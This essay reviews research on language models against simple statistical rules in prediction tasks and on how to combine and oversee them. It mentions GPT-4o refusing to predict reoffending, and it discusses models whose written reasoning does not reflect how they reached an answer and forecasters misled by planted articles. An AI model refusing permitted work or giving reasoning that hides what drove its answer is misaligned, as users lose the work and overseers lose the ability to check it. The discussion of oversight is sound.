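*Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) compares Cedar, a language-model system that reasons through the records in several stages, with persistence, a rule that predicts each patient's condition will stay the same. Cedar scored higher on six of seven outcomes, by 0.035 to 0.083 in AUC. Persistence scored higher on microalbuminuria, an early sign of kidney damage (0.872 against 0.846), which was the outcome that changed least often. Cedar had much more information than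 the rule, so its higher scores don't show that it uses information better. The paper also argues against adding reasoning stages, because the most common type of error did not come from too little reasoning.

### Mood scores in HARBOR

*HARBOR* (Siddhant, 2025) compared general-purpose language models with logistic regression, and the language models did much worse. The task was to estimate a patient's mood in a given month, on a scale from −3 (severe depression) to +3 (severe mania). The inputs included sleep, steps, blood tests, spending and scores on depression and anxiety questionnaires. The estimates were compared with the patient's own rating.

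| Predictor | Exact score right | Correlation with the patient's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 54% | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 27% | 0.32 |
| Grok 4.1 | 27% | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 0.79 |
| HARBOR, a language model trained for this task | 69% | 0.91 |

Measured by correlation, three of the four general models followed the rises and falls in the scores almost as well as the regression did, but they rarely gave the exact number. They may not have known how these patients used the scale, for example whether an ordinary bad month was a −1 or a −2. The regression could learn this from 48 training months. But when the language models received the same 48 months as examples, the best of them still got only 37% right, so unfamiliarity with the scale can't be the whole explanation.

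All the data came from three people, and the test set contained only 48 patient-months. The regression had usually been trained on other months from the same person, and its accuracy fell to 41% when Siddhant split the data by patient. HARBOR predicted about seven more of the 48 months correctly than the regression did, which could be luck. The prompt also told the models to reply with only a number, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of written reasoning.

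### Loans and reoffending

Statistical models also ranked borrowers better than language models did. *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?* (Prahallad, 2026) tested a language model, given a few solved examples, on a public dataset of credit-card customers. Its AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.79 for a random forest. The language model caught more of the people who defaulted, but a predictor can always do that by flagging more customers, which also produces more false alarms. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri et al., 2025), a method based on decision trees reached an AUC of 0.73 on loan defaults, and the best of three small open-weight language models, given no examples, reached 0.67.

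The evidence on reoffending is poorer. In 2024, some models did not always make a prediction. For example, *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024) reproduces a response in which GPT-4o declined to predict whether a defendant with two prior convictions would reoffend.

*AgenticSimLaw* (2026) comes close to testing reasoning and statistical rules together. It compares direct answers with chain-of-thought answers on 100 reoffending cases and reports results for standard statistical models. Chain-of-thought reasoning appears to raise GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 48% to 71% and Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 34% to 71%.

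But the paper's counts of right and wrong predictions don't match these percentages. They match only if the labels of two columns were swapped, and in that case both models gave the same answer for all 100 people when they reasoned. Since 71 of the 100 people had the same outcome, always predicting that outcome would give 71% accuracy. None of the four general-purpose models in the table did better than that, with or without reasoning.

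*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) added a language model's predictions of reoffending to a regression that already contained the recorded facts about each defendant. The predictions made no significant difference. But the recorded facts, including criminal history, also predicted reoffending poorly, so the language model had few useful cues.

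### When there are few past cases

Language models do best against statistical models when there are few cases with known outcomes to learn from. Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Even Need More Data?*, tested small or older language models on 32 real datasets without giving them any such cases. Most of the models averaged an AUC of 0.65 to 0.72. TabPFN, a statistical model trained in advance on artificial tables, did slightly better with 16 such cases from each dataset.

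The scoring was generous. If any predictor ranked people in the wrong order and got an AUC of 0.3, the researchers counted it as 0.7, the score it would get with its predictions reversed. But someone with no solved cases wouldn't know to reverse them.

Zhu and colleagues also didn't list a unit-weighted sum among the baselines for these comparisons. This rule gives every measurement equal weight and needs no past outcomes, because a doctor can decide whether each measurement raises or lowers the risk. By Dawes's estimate, a regression with the 17 measurements in the hospital records would need about 250 to 340 cases before it beat equal weights, so with ten cases the unit-weighted sum is the natural comparison for GPT-4o.

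### ForecastBench and the market price

World events often have no table of similar past cases. ForecastBench, a continuing test of forecasts run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses other comparisons. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that half of the 500 questions in each round, such as whether riots in a country will increase, come from data series, and the other half come from prediction markets and similar forecasting websites.

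The lowest standard is a naive forecaster who always answers 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. The highest human standard is a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In October 2025, they scored 0.081 after an adjustment for question difficulty, and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101.

On market questions, forecasters can also be compared with the market price, which gives the crowd's probability. Models on the main leaderboard receive this price, so they can do well by repeating it. For example, if the prices for three events are 90%, 20% and 70%, and only the first and third happen, a model that repeats the prices will have given high probabilities to the two events that happened and a low probability to the one that didn't.

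| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score | Difference from the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the price | 90%, 20%, 70% | 0.047 | 0 |
| Ignores the price | 70%, 40%, 60% | 0.137 | +0.090 |
| Improves on the price | 95%, 15%, 80% | 0.022 | −0.025 |

A forecaster that copies the market price gets an excellent Brier score without knowing anything about the events. Subtracting the market's score reveals this, because the difference is zero. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts, and that it gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

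When Prahallad added the random forest's probability to the language model's prompt, the model's AUC rose from 0.72 to 0.78, just below the forest's 0.79.

In July 2026, the institute reported that AI models had probably reached parity with superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasting services, objected that the human forecasts were two years old. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analyzed the market questions as of August 11, 2026. An AI system called Cassi scored 76.6 and the superforecasters scored 75.6 on an index where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. A forecaster who copied the market price in the prompt would have scored about 70.9.

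Of 527 forecasters, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was reliably more accurate after a correction for multiple testing. Dominus describes this as losing to the price they were shown, but the test used the price from ten days later, when the forecasts were due. A forecaster who copied the older price exactly would also tend to lose, by about 0.008 in Brier score. Some of the 442 may therefore have done no better or worse than the price they were shown.

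Another of Dominus's comparisons avoids this problem. ForecastBench runs its own models on the same questions with and without the price in the prompt. Their median score was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. They would have done better by copying the price exactly.

This comparison still differs from the ones on loans and patients, because a market price combines the judgments of many people, some of whom may use models themselves. A model that predicts worse than the market would not necessarily predict worse than a formula.

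### An experiment that would test both questions

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a convincing study that varies one model's reasoning effort and also tests a simple rule on the same cases. Renda and colleagues did something similar in *OpenEstimate*, but their questions were about population statistics, not individual people.

Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, came closest to comparing reasoning models with statistical rules on the same patients. They asked two open-weight models whether each of 3,228 intensive-care patients would die, and measured risk by the probability of the word "yes" or "no". These probabilities varied widely when the models answered directly. When the models reasoned first, nearly all the probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, which made it hard to rank patients by risk. The extreme probabilities partly reflect how the researchers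 measured risk, because many of the written arguments ended with a prediction, such as that the patient was likely to die, and the final word repeated it.

They also trained copies of a small model in different ways and tested them on another set of intensive-care patients:

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Small model trained to answer directly | 0.864 |
| Small model trained to give reasons for one outcome | 0.838 |
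| Small model trained to give reasons for both outcomes | 0.869 |
| GPT-5.1 at medium effort, without this training | 0.839 |
| GRU-D, a neural network for medical measurements | 0.871 |

Reasoning for only one outcome made the small model's predictions worse, and considering both outcomes removed the harm. But the one-sided version had been trained on arguments for the correct outcome, and it didn't know the correct outcome for new patients. The statistical models it was compared with were also neural networks, so the study doesn't show how well a simple sum would have predicted.

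A better experiment could use students' exam results, since schools record them for everyone:

1. Collect ten cues for about 1,000 students whose exams take place after the model's training ended.
2. Have one model predict each student's chance of passing with no reasoning and at low, medium and high effort. Keep the prompt the same, and run each setting five times to measure inconsistency.
3. Give the same cues to a unit-weighted rule and a logistic regression, using an earlier year's students to fit the regression and to convert the unit-weighted totals into probabilities. Include the overall pass rate as the lowest standard.
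4. Repeat the model's predictions with some of those earlier students and their results in the prompt, and fit the rules again to only those students. This would show whether a loss came from a lack of known outcomes.
5. Fit a weighted sum to the model's predictions at each setting, to see whether longer reasoning moves weight toward weak cues.

The number of students matters because the differences may be small. If the gap between two predictors' squared errors has a standard deviation of 0.1 from student to student, researchers need about 800 students for an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of 0.01. With 113 cases, they could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.026 or more.

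The experiment needs several datasets, however large each one is. It should include a task where one cue dominates, as in the grades data, a task where many features matter, as in the apartments data, and a task where the direction of one cue's effect depends on another cue.

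## How to combine a simple baseline with a model's judgment

An organization can combine a rule with a language model by starting from the rule's prediction, the *baseline*, and adjusting it using the model's judgment, but only as far as past cases justify. Even a model that predicts worse than the rule can improve the final prediction this way, if it uses information that the rule misses.

### Building the baseline

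Suppose a college wants to know which first-year students are likely to leave before their second year, so that advisers can offer help. It could build a baseline like this:

1. Define the criterion so that someone other than the forecaster records it. "Not enrolled on October 1 of the second year" works, because the registrar has this for every student. "Struggling" doesn't, because the advisers would have to judge it themselves.
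2. Choose a few cues that the college has for every student when it makes the prediction. Here they are failing a course in the first term, working more than 20 hours a week, and living more than an hour away. A request to send grades to another college would predict leaving very well, but it often comes too late to be useful.
3. Fix the sign of each cue from what advisers already know, then the weights. Unit weights are the safer choice unless the college has at least 15 to 20 past cases per cue.
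4. Convert the totals into probabilities, using the outcomes of past students.
5. Test the rule on students who played no part in building it.

With unit weights, the total is just the number of warning signs. The numbers below are invented.

| Warning signs | Past students | Left | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| 1 | 300 | 36 | 12% |
| 2 | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| 3 | 100 | 35 | 35% |

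On these 1,000 students, the rule's Brier score is 0.105, compared with 0.114 for predicting the overall rate, 13%, for every student. This modest improvement may shrink on new students. Students from a later year make a better test than a random part of the same year, because they also show whether the rule still works when conditions change. Petersen describes a 2018 comparison of formulas for diagnosing bipolar disorder in which the most complex formula did best on the original sample but lost the most accuracy on an outside sample.

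### Moving part of the way toward the model

Say a student has two warning signs, so her baseline is 20%. A language model reads her file, including her adviser's notes, and estimates 60%. The college can move part of the way from the first number to the second with this formula:

logit(p) = logit(b) + w × [logit(m) − logit(b)]

Here b is the baseline, m is the model's estimate, p is the final prediction, and w is the weight on the model's judgment, usually between 0 and 1. The logit, or log-odds, of a probability q is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(q / (1 − q)).

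If the baseline is 20%, its odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25, and their logarithm is −1.39. If the model's estimate is 60%, its odds are 1.5, and their logarithm is 0.41. The difference between the logarithms is 1.79. Giving the model's estimate a weight of 0.3 raises the baseline's log odds by 0.3 × 1.79, or 0.54, to −0.85. That equals odds of 0.43, or a probability of 30%.

An ordinary weighted average of the two percentages would give 32%, so the choice of scale hardly matters here, but it matters more near 0% and 100%. On the log-odds scale, going from 1% to 2% is about as big a step as going from 33% to 50%, because both double the odds.

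| Baseline | Model's estimate | Weighted average, w = 0.3 | Log-odds, w = 0.3 | Log-odds with a cap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 32% | 30% | 30% |
| 1% | 20% | 6.7% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 99% | 44% | 60% | 40% |

The last row shows that this formula can give extreme estimates too much influence. An estimate of 99% is so extreme in log-odds that even at a low weight it raises the final prediction to three times the baseline, and an estimate of 100% would make the final prediction 100% at any weight above zero. Reasoning models can produce such estimates, as they did for intensive-care patients in *TRIAGE*.

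A cap of 1 limits the damage by letting the model move the baseline by at most 1 in log-odds, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7. A baseline of 20% can rise only to 40% or fall to 8%. The cap doesn't affect ordinary adjustments, as the first two rows show, but it also blocks large adjustments that are correct, so the college needs a separate way to deal with exceptional cases.

### Setting the weight from past outcomes

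Past outcomes should determine how much weight the model's estimate gets. Suppose the college finds 200 earlier students for whom the baseline was 20% and the model's estimate was about 60%. If 60 of them left, the right prediction for the group was 30%, which is a quarter of the way from the baseline to the model's estimate, so the right weight was 0.25. The weight would have been 0 if 40 had left, matching the baseline, and 1 if 120 had left, matching the model's estimate.

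The expected Brier score, where lower is better, shows what the model adds. When 30% of a group leave, a prediction of 30% scores 0.21. Any other prediction adds the square of its distance from 30%, so the baseline scores 0.22 and the model's 60% scores 0.30. The model alone is much worse than the baseline, but combining the two gives a better score than either.

Few students will have the same pair of predictions, so the college can instead try weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on for all its past students, choose the weight with the lowest average Brier score, and check it on another year's students. If the combined prediction doesn't beat the baseline on that second group, the college should use the baseline alone.

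Estimating the weight takes many past cases. If the two predictions typically differ by about 20 percentage points, such as 20% and 40%, 100 cases determine the weight only to within about 0.45 either way, which is hardly enough to tell a useful model from a useless one. With 1,000 cases, the margin is about 0.14.

The past cases must also have outcomes the model couldn't have seen in training, or the model's weight will be too high. Each weight applies only to one model, one prompt and one reasoning effort. Fitting separate weights at low and high effort also shows whether longer reasoning adds anything to the baseline.

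Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, describes a weight that changes from case to case. The model answers each question K times, and the weight on its average answer, in log-odds, is:

w = Kτ² / (Kτ² + σ²)

σ measures how much the answers to this question disagree, and τ measures how far good forecasts usually lie from the baseline. With five answers and a τ of 0.5, the weight is 0.83 if σ is 0.5 and only 0.24 if σ is 2. An inconsistent model therefore has less influence.

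Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. One of Murphy's questions was whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025. The model's five answers averaged 57%, but the site didn't make the change. The lowest answer, 28%, came from the only run that considered that the site used static map images, which are slow to update.

### Meehl's broken leg

Some facts justify ignoring the baseline altogether. Petersen quotes Meehl's 1957 example, in which an equation uses a professor's age, academic specialty and introversion score to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the movies tonight. If the family doctor then reports that the professor has just broken his leg, any sensible person would drop the prediction.

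None of the 750 cases used to build and test the equation involved a broken leg, so nobody could have estimated a weight for that cue, and the equation leaves it out. But Meehl points out that the sociologist still has good grounds for confidence, because a broken leg is one of a class of injuries that keep people from moving around, and going to the movies requires that.

This suggests that an *override*, a decision to depart from the baseline in a particular case, is reasonable when it rests on a fact that the rule omits and that is too rare for past cases to show its effect. There should also be a strong, checkable reason to think the fact decides the outcome. For example, an override is reasonable for a student who has already accepted a place at another college, even if she has no warning signs. Seeming homesick doesn't justify an override, because homesickness is common enough that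 the college can record it for everyone and find out how much it matters.

Petersen writes that people too often think their own case is the exception, and cites a 2019 review by Garb and Wood, which found that letting clinicians override formulas consistently lowers accuracy. A language model could easily have the same problem, since it can write a plausible argument for treating almost any student as an exception. Asking the model to name one decisive fact for a person to verify would at least make its reasons easier to check.

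### Counting right and wrong overrides

An organization can test whether overrides help by recording both the rule's answer and the final answer before the outcome is known. Suppose a rule answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 750 right. Someone overrides it in 100 of these cases and is right in 40 of them. The rule was right in the other 60, so the overrides reduced the number of correct answers from 750 to 730.

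| Cases | Number | Right by the rule | Right after overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 900 | 690 | 690 |
| Overridden | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 750 | 730 |

With only two possible answers, an override is right exactly when the rule is wrong. The rule would therefore have been right in the other 60 cases, so the overrides produced 20 fewer correct answers. Overrides break even when 50% of them are right, however accurate the rule is overall.

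The person in this example has some skill. Since the rule is wrong in 25% of all cases, overrides chosen at random would be right about 25% of the time. Hers are right 40% of the time, so she is finding cases where the rule is unusually weak, but not weak enough to justify reversing it. A partial adjustment would work better, because it would mark those cases as uncertain.

The break-even rate changes when one mistake is worse than the other. In the earlier medical example, treating a healthy patient did 3 units of harm and failing to treat a sick one did 7. Overrides that lead to treatment therefore reduce harm on average if they are right more than 30% of the time, while overrides that withhold treatment have to be right more than 70% of the time.

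A hundred overrides are barely enough to estimate how often overriding the rule is right. If 40 are right, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 30% to 50%. A person who overrides a rule ten times a year would take ten years to reach a hundred, so organizations may have to pool overrides across people by the type of reason given.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied overrides at 15 firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service job. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked. The main measure of success was how long workers stayed, because turnover was expensive. The median worker left after 99 days, and the first several weeks were paid training.

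The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant while someone with a better color on the test went unhired. On average, the 445 managers made about 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Managers with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired workers who stayed 6% to 7% less time, even when the researchers compared managers at the same location with similar applicants. If managers had made exceptions because they knew something the test didn't measure, those who made more exceptions should have hired workers who stayed at least as long.

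Managers who make many exceptions might differ in other ways, so this comparison isn't conclusive. The firms' records also don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one declined would appear to have made an exception. But the pattern held when the researchers kept only groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs.

The researchers also looked at applicants whom managers had passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed 12% longer. Greens passed over for yellows stayed only 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance. This fits the idea that small departures from a rule do little harm and large ones do more. At the firms that measured output per hour, the researchers found no sign that exceptions brought in more productive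 workers.

The study shows that managers overused or misused their discretion. No firm hired by color alone, so the study doesn't show that firms should have done so.

### Judges who overruled a bail score

Bail decisions are harder to study because, as with parole, nobody can see how the people kept in jail would have behaved if released. So when a judge overrides a score to detain someone, researchers have no outcome to check her decision against.

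Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) avoided this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, which studied 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city. A points-based score recommended release or detention, and 62 judges made the final decisions. The judges overrode 12% of the release recommendations and 54% of the detention recommendations.

A judge may override the score because she prefers to release more people, which isn't a mistake in prediction. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the score at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been arrested again if she had instead released the 80% with the lowest predicted risk.

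To estimate this, the researchers relied on judges receiving cases more or less at random. Among defendants below a given score, some judges released nearly everyone and others released fewer. They plotted each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate, then extended the pattern to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone in that group had gone free. Without this step, the data would have been compatible with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the score.

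At the judges' own release rates, their discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the score, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The more accurate and less accurate judges used the recorded facts in much the same way and overrode the score about equally often. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the score lacked. In a survey, the more accurate judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the less accurate judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the less accurate judges detained more low-risk defendants, although that arrest was not evidence about the people now before them.

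Letting only the best 10% of judges override the score would be difficult, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify them reliably, and they had about as many years of experience as the other judges. Teaching all judges which extra facts are worth considering may be more practical, though the study didn't test this. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed research on risk scores in courts and found that judges often override them, but that there is little evidence on when this improves decisions.

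### Allowing small changes

Forbidding all changes can also backfire. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people become less willing to use an algorithm after watching it make predictions, even if they see it do better than a human forecaster. They lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, people chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm, with money at stake. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and their results improved. This was true even when they could make only small changes.

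The improvement came from more people using the algorithm, so it doesn't show that their changes made the forecasts better. It is still a practical argument for allowing capped adjustments. A college that lets advisers adjust each prediction slightly could end up with better predictions than one where advisers ignore the formula because they can't change its predictions. The argument doesn't apply to a language model, because the college can instruct it to use the formula.

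### Putting the baseline in the prompt

Instead of calculating an adjustment, the college could tell the model that the baseline is 20% and ask it for a final answer. This takes less work, but nobody knows how much weight the model gave the baseline.

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested a related approach in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. They gave four models 100 yes-or-no questions about events in December 2024, using 38 prompts. One prompt asked only for a probability. The table shows how some of the others changed the Brier score, which was about 0.22 on average. A negative number is an improvement.

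| Instruction added to the prompt | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 |
| Start from the historical frequency of similar events, then adjust | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose, evaluate and select an answer | +0.033 |

The improvements were small, and none was statistically significant in the main analysis. The first two were significant in a simpler analysis, but that analysis didn't account for repeated questions. The two harmful effects were significant in both analyses. Forecasts made with the Bayesian prompt were the furthest from 50%, at an average distance of 20 percentage points compared with 13 for the plain prompt, so the Bayesian prompt seems to have made the models more confident without making them more accurate.

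In a second study, the researchers combined the more promising instructions and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. No combination reliably improved the results. All these models are now old, and newer ones may respond differently.

More importantly, the models had to estimate the historical frequency themselves. If a model estimates that such events happen half the time when they happen a fifth of the time, starting from that estimate won't help. The study therefore doesn't show what happens when the prompt includes a baseline calculated from data.

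Other results suggest that a calculated baseline helps a great deal, but often because the baseline is better than the model's own judgment. Prahallad's language model came close to the random forest's accuracy, but didn't pass it, when its prompt included the forest's estimates. ForecastBench's models gained in the same way from seeing the market price.

Murphy's system is an exception. It uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to search the web in several steps, and after each step the model updates a probability and a short summary of the evidence. The prompt includes the market price if there is one, and otherwise how often similar questions turned out "yes". On 400 ForecastBench questions, Murphy compared the system with a baseline that only repeats these numbers. On ForecastBench's index, where always answering 50% scores 50, the system scored 73.3 and the baseline 69.9. None of the three other AI systems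 tested was significantly better than the baseline overall.

Most of the lead came from questions about data series, such as temperatures and share prices. The 2.3-point lead on market questions could be due to chance. Some of the lead on data questions had little to do with the model's judgment, because the model handled seasonal temperatures so badly that Murphy replaced it on those questions with a formula that looks up similar past cases.

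### Correcting the forecast outside the model

Calculations outside the model can also correct its habitual errors. Platt scaling does this with two numbers, a and b, that make past forecasts fit past outcomes as well as possible:

logit(corrected p) = a × logit(p) + b

If a is below 1, the correction pulls overconfident forecasts toward 50%, and b shifts all of them up or down. Murphy's hierarchical version adds a separate shift, δ, for each source of questions, because the model was overconfident about some sources and underconfident about others. If a is 0.8, b is 0 and δ is −0.3 for one market, a forecast of 70% becomes 66% after the first correction and 59% after the shift. The fitting procedure penalizes large values of δ, so the correction for a source with only a few past questions stays close to the general one.

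The evidence for such corrections is mixed. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that averaging several independent forecasts was far more accurate than using one, and that Platt scaling then brought the system to the level of superforecasters. Murphy found no clear overall gain from calibrating Gemini 3.1 Pro. For another model, Kimi K2.5, hierarchical calibration added about 1 point when the prompt included the market price and 1.8 points when it didn't, apparently because a good baseline in the prompt leaves less to correct. These gains may be slightly overstated, because forecasts of the same question at other dates could be used to fit the correction.

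Murphy also tried updating the probability with a formula instead of leaving it to the model. The model rated how well each piece of evidence fitted a "yes" and a "no", and the formula combined these ratings with the starting probability. On 80 questions, the starting probability alone scored 63.1, the best version of the formula 65.7, and the model's own updated probability 70.4. The formula worked best when it gave each piece of evidence about a third of its full weight, and one version worked best when it ignored the evidence completely. Moving the arithmetic outside the model therefore doesn't help if the model's ratings are poor.

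None of these studies directly tests whether it is better to give a model the baseline or to combine the same baseline with the model's independent estimate. Until one does, an organization with enough past cases has good reason to keep the baseline out of the prompt at first, so that it can measure how accurate the model is alone and how much weight its estimate deserves. If the model has seen the baseline, its estimate partly reflects it, and a formula that adds the baseline again may count it twice.

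## Whether oversight of high-stakes decisions should start from a simple rule

A baseline can also help the people who are responsible for a decision, such as parole commissioners who must approve or reject a language model's recommendation. They could use a simple rule in three ways:

- The rule makes the decision.
- The rule sets a starting point, and a person or model departs from it only for recorded reasons.
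- The rule raises an alarm. A person or model decides without it, and someone takes a second look if the result is far from the rule's prediction.

### What people can check on a worksheet

A prisoner can check a worksheet himself. Suppose one of the two convictions in the earlier Salient Factor Score example belongs to another man with the same name. Removing it raises the prisoner's score from 5 to 6, which moves him from a fair risk to a good one. If a language model made the prediction, he would need someone to run it again on the corrected file, probably many times, because its answer can change between runs even when the file stays the same.

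Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for models that people can understand directly. The alternative is often to explain a complicated or secret model with a simpler one that imitates it. If the imitation matches the original 90% of the time, its explanation is wrong in one case in ten, and nobody knows which cases. Even when the two models agree, they may use different cues.

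A short rule also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that many American courts use to predict reoffending. Its survey has more than 130 items. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of such surveys will contain at least one mistake, compared with 6% of six-item worksheets. But the tool's maker says most of the items don't affect the risk score. If that's true, this comparison exaggerates the harm.

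People can also see what a worksheet leaves out. COMPAS scores don't depend on how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who can read the rule knows which facts it includes, so she is less likely to count one twice or leave one out.

### Whether simplicity costs accuracy

Dressel and Farid (2018) compared COMPAS's recidivism predictions with those of much simpler rules for defendants from Broward County, Florida, in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, COMPAS was right 65.4% of the time and a regression with seven cues 66.6%, not a significant difference. A regression with only age and number of past convictions did about as well. Online volunteers with little or no criminal justice expertise were also about as accurate as COMPAS.

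The study described COMPAS as using 137 features. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objected that most of these measure a person's needs and are not used to predict risk. An article in the AI Incident Database reports that the company said the real number was six. Dressel and Farid replied that two features matched COMPAS regardless of how many it used. If Equivant is right, the study compared one short rule with another, so it is weaker evidence that simple rules can match complex ones.

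Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got similar results on the same data. On three other datasets, the formulas beat the volunteers. In two of these, some volunteers read about ten further risk factors, such as employment and drug use. The table shows the percentage of all reoffenders who were in the half of the group that each method rated riskiest. Choosing half the group at random would include 50% of them.

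| Group | Volunteers | LSI-R, an existing checklist | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 311 people under supervision, 29% reoffended | 57% | 62% | 66% |
| 1,954 people on probation, 9% reoffended | 58% | 74% | 80% |

This reply compares people with formulas, so it doesn't contradict the claim that simple formulas do as well as complex ones. The formulas that beat people were a checklist and a plain regression, and the regression's lead over the checklist may come partly from being fitted to local outcomes. However, the regression ranked people better with the extra risk factors than without them, so two cues can be too few, though a rule with a dozen is still short enough to work out by hand.

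Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed evidence on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older formulas. They suggest that machine learning can add little because courts record only a few facts about each person, such as age and criminal history. Rudin accepts that deep learning is far better at recognizing images. Complex models also had a clear lead in the Walmart sales competition, so an organization has to measure how much accuracy it would lose by using a simple rule for its own task.

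Rudin adds that a readable model can help people improve the data. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Performance improved much more when the team used its understanding of the results to correct the data.

### Reading the model's reasoning instead

Laqueur and Copus found that the best language model's justifications didn't reliably explain its parole predictions. This is one reason to doubt that overseers could do without a rule by reading a model's reasoning and spotting the mistakes.

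In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) removed one news article at a time from the prompt of a model trained to forecast news events. In 460 cases, the removal changed the forecast by more than five percentage points, but in 107 of those (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it normally does between runs. Some of the 107 forecast changes may be due to chance, because each forecast was an average of only three answers. If single answers vary with a standard deviation of ten points, two such averages will differ by more than five points about half the time, even with the same articles.

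The reasoning was more revealing when the researchers planted a misleading article. The model adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81% of 489 questions, and adopted it without mention on only 12 questions. Someone reading the reasoning could therefore often notice a suspicious source.

The researchers also made a larger model answer immediately by giving it an empty reasoning section. Its immediate answer matched the one it gave after reasoning on 67% of questions, and its stated confidence was nearly the same. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

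They read these immediate answers from the model's output probabilities. In a separate test, they trained small classifiers, called probes, on the smaller model's internal activity. Before the model did any reasoning, the probes could distinguish forecasts that would prove right from those that would prove wrong, with an AUC of about 0.76.

Other researchers have used probes to find the answer itself. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found that models often settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that probes could detect the final answers of two large models in their internal activity long before someone could predict those answers by reading the reasoning.

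An overseer who reads sensible reasoning still can't tell how much each cue counted, while a worksheet shows this exactly. The reasons may be true even when the answer came first, as when a doctor recognizes measles at once and then correctly points to the rash. Reasoning can also affect the answer, since longer reasoning did change the grade predictions.

### Flawed records

A rule fitted to inaccurate records will reproduce their errors. Suppose 30% of the people released in each of two neighborhoods commit a new crime, but police catch 80% of the offenders in one neighborhood and 40% in the other. The recorded rates would be 24% and 12%, so a rule that uses neighborhood would rate people from the first as twice as risky, and a test against the same records would seem to confirm it.

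Removing a sensitive cue may not help. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that age correlates with race in American criminal data, and that ignoring gender can make predictions for women too high.

The best reply is that a language model has the same problem if people judge it by the same records, and that bias is easier to find in a rule whose weights are public. The news organization ProPublica accused COMPAS, a secret risk score, of racial bias partly because ProPublica's own approximation of the score depended on race. Rudin argues that COMPAS may depend only on cues that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history. Publishing the formula would have shown whether it used race directly.

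But publishing a rule's weights doesn't fix a poor choice of outcome to predict. Courts can avoid some of the problem by predicting missed court dates, which they record themselves, instead of crimes, which police may not discover. If nobody can estimate how inaccurate the records are, the rule's score is a poor starting point for oversight.

### Gaming the rule

Once people know which cues a rule uses, they may change the cues without changing the outcome. If a parole board gave a point for finishing a welding course, prisoners with no interest in welding would enroll. Finishing the course would then be a weaker predictor, even if it had been a good one among those who chose it freely.

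Rudin replies that gaming is a sign of bad design, because improving a credit score should require becoming more creditworthy. Such a design works only when the cue helps cause the outcome. A parole board can also rely on facts that are hard to fake, such as age and past convictions, though a prisoner cannot improve them.

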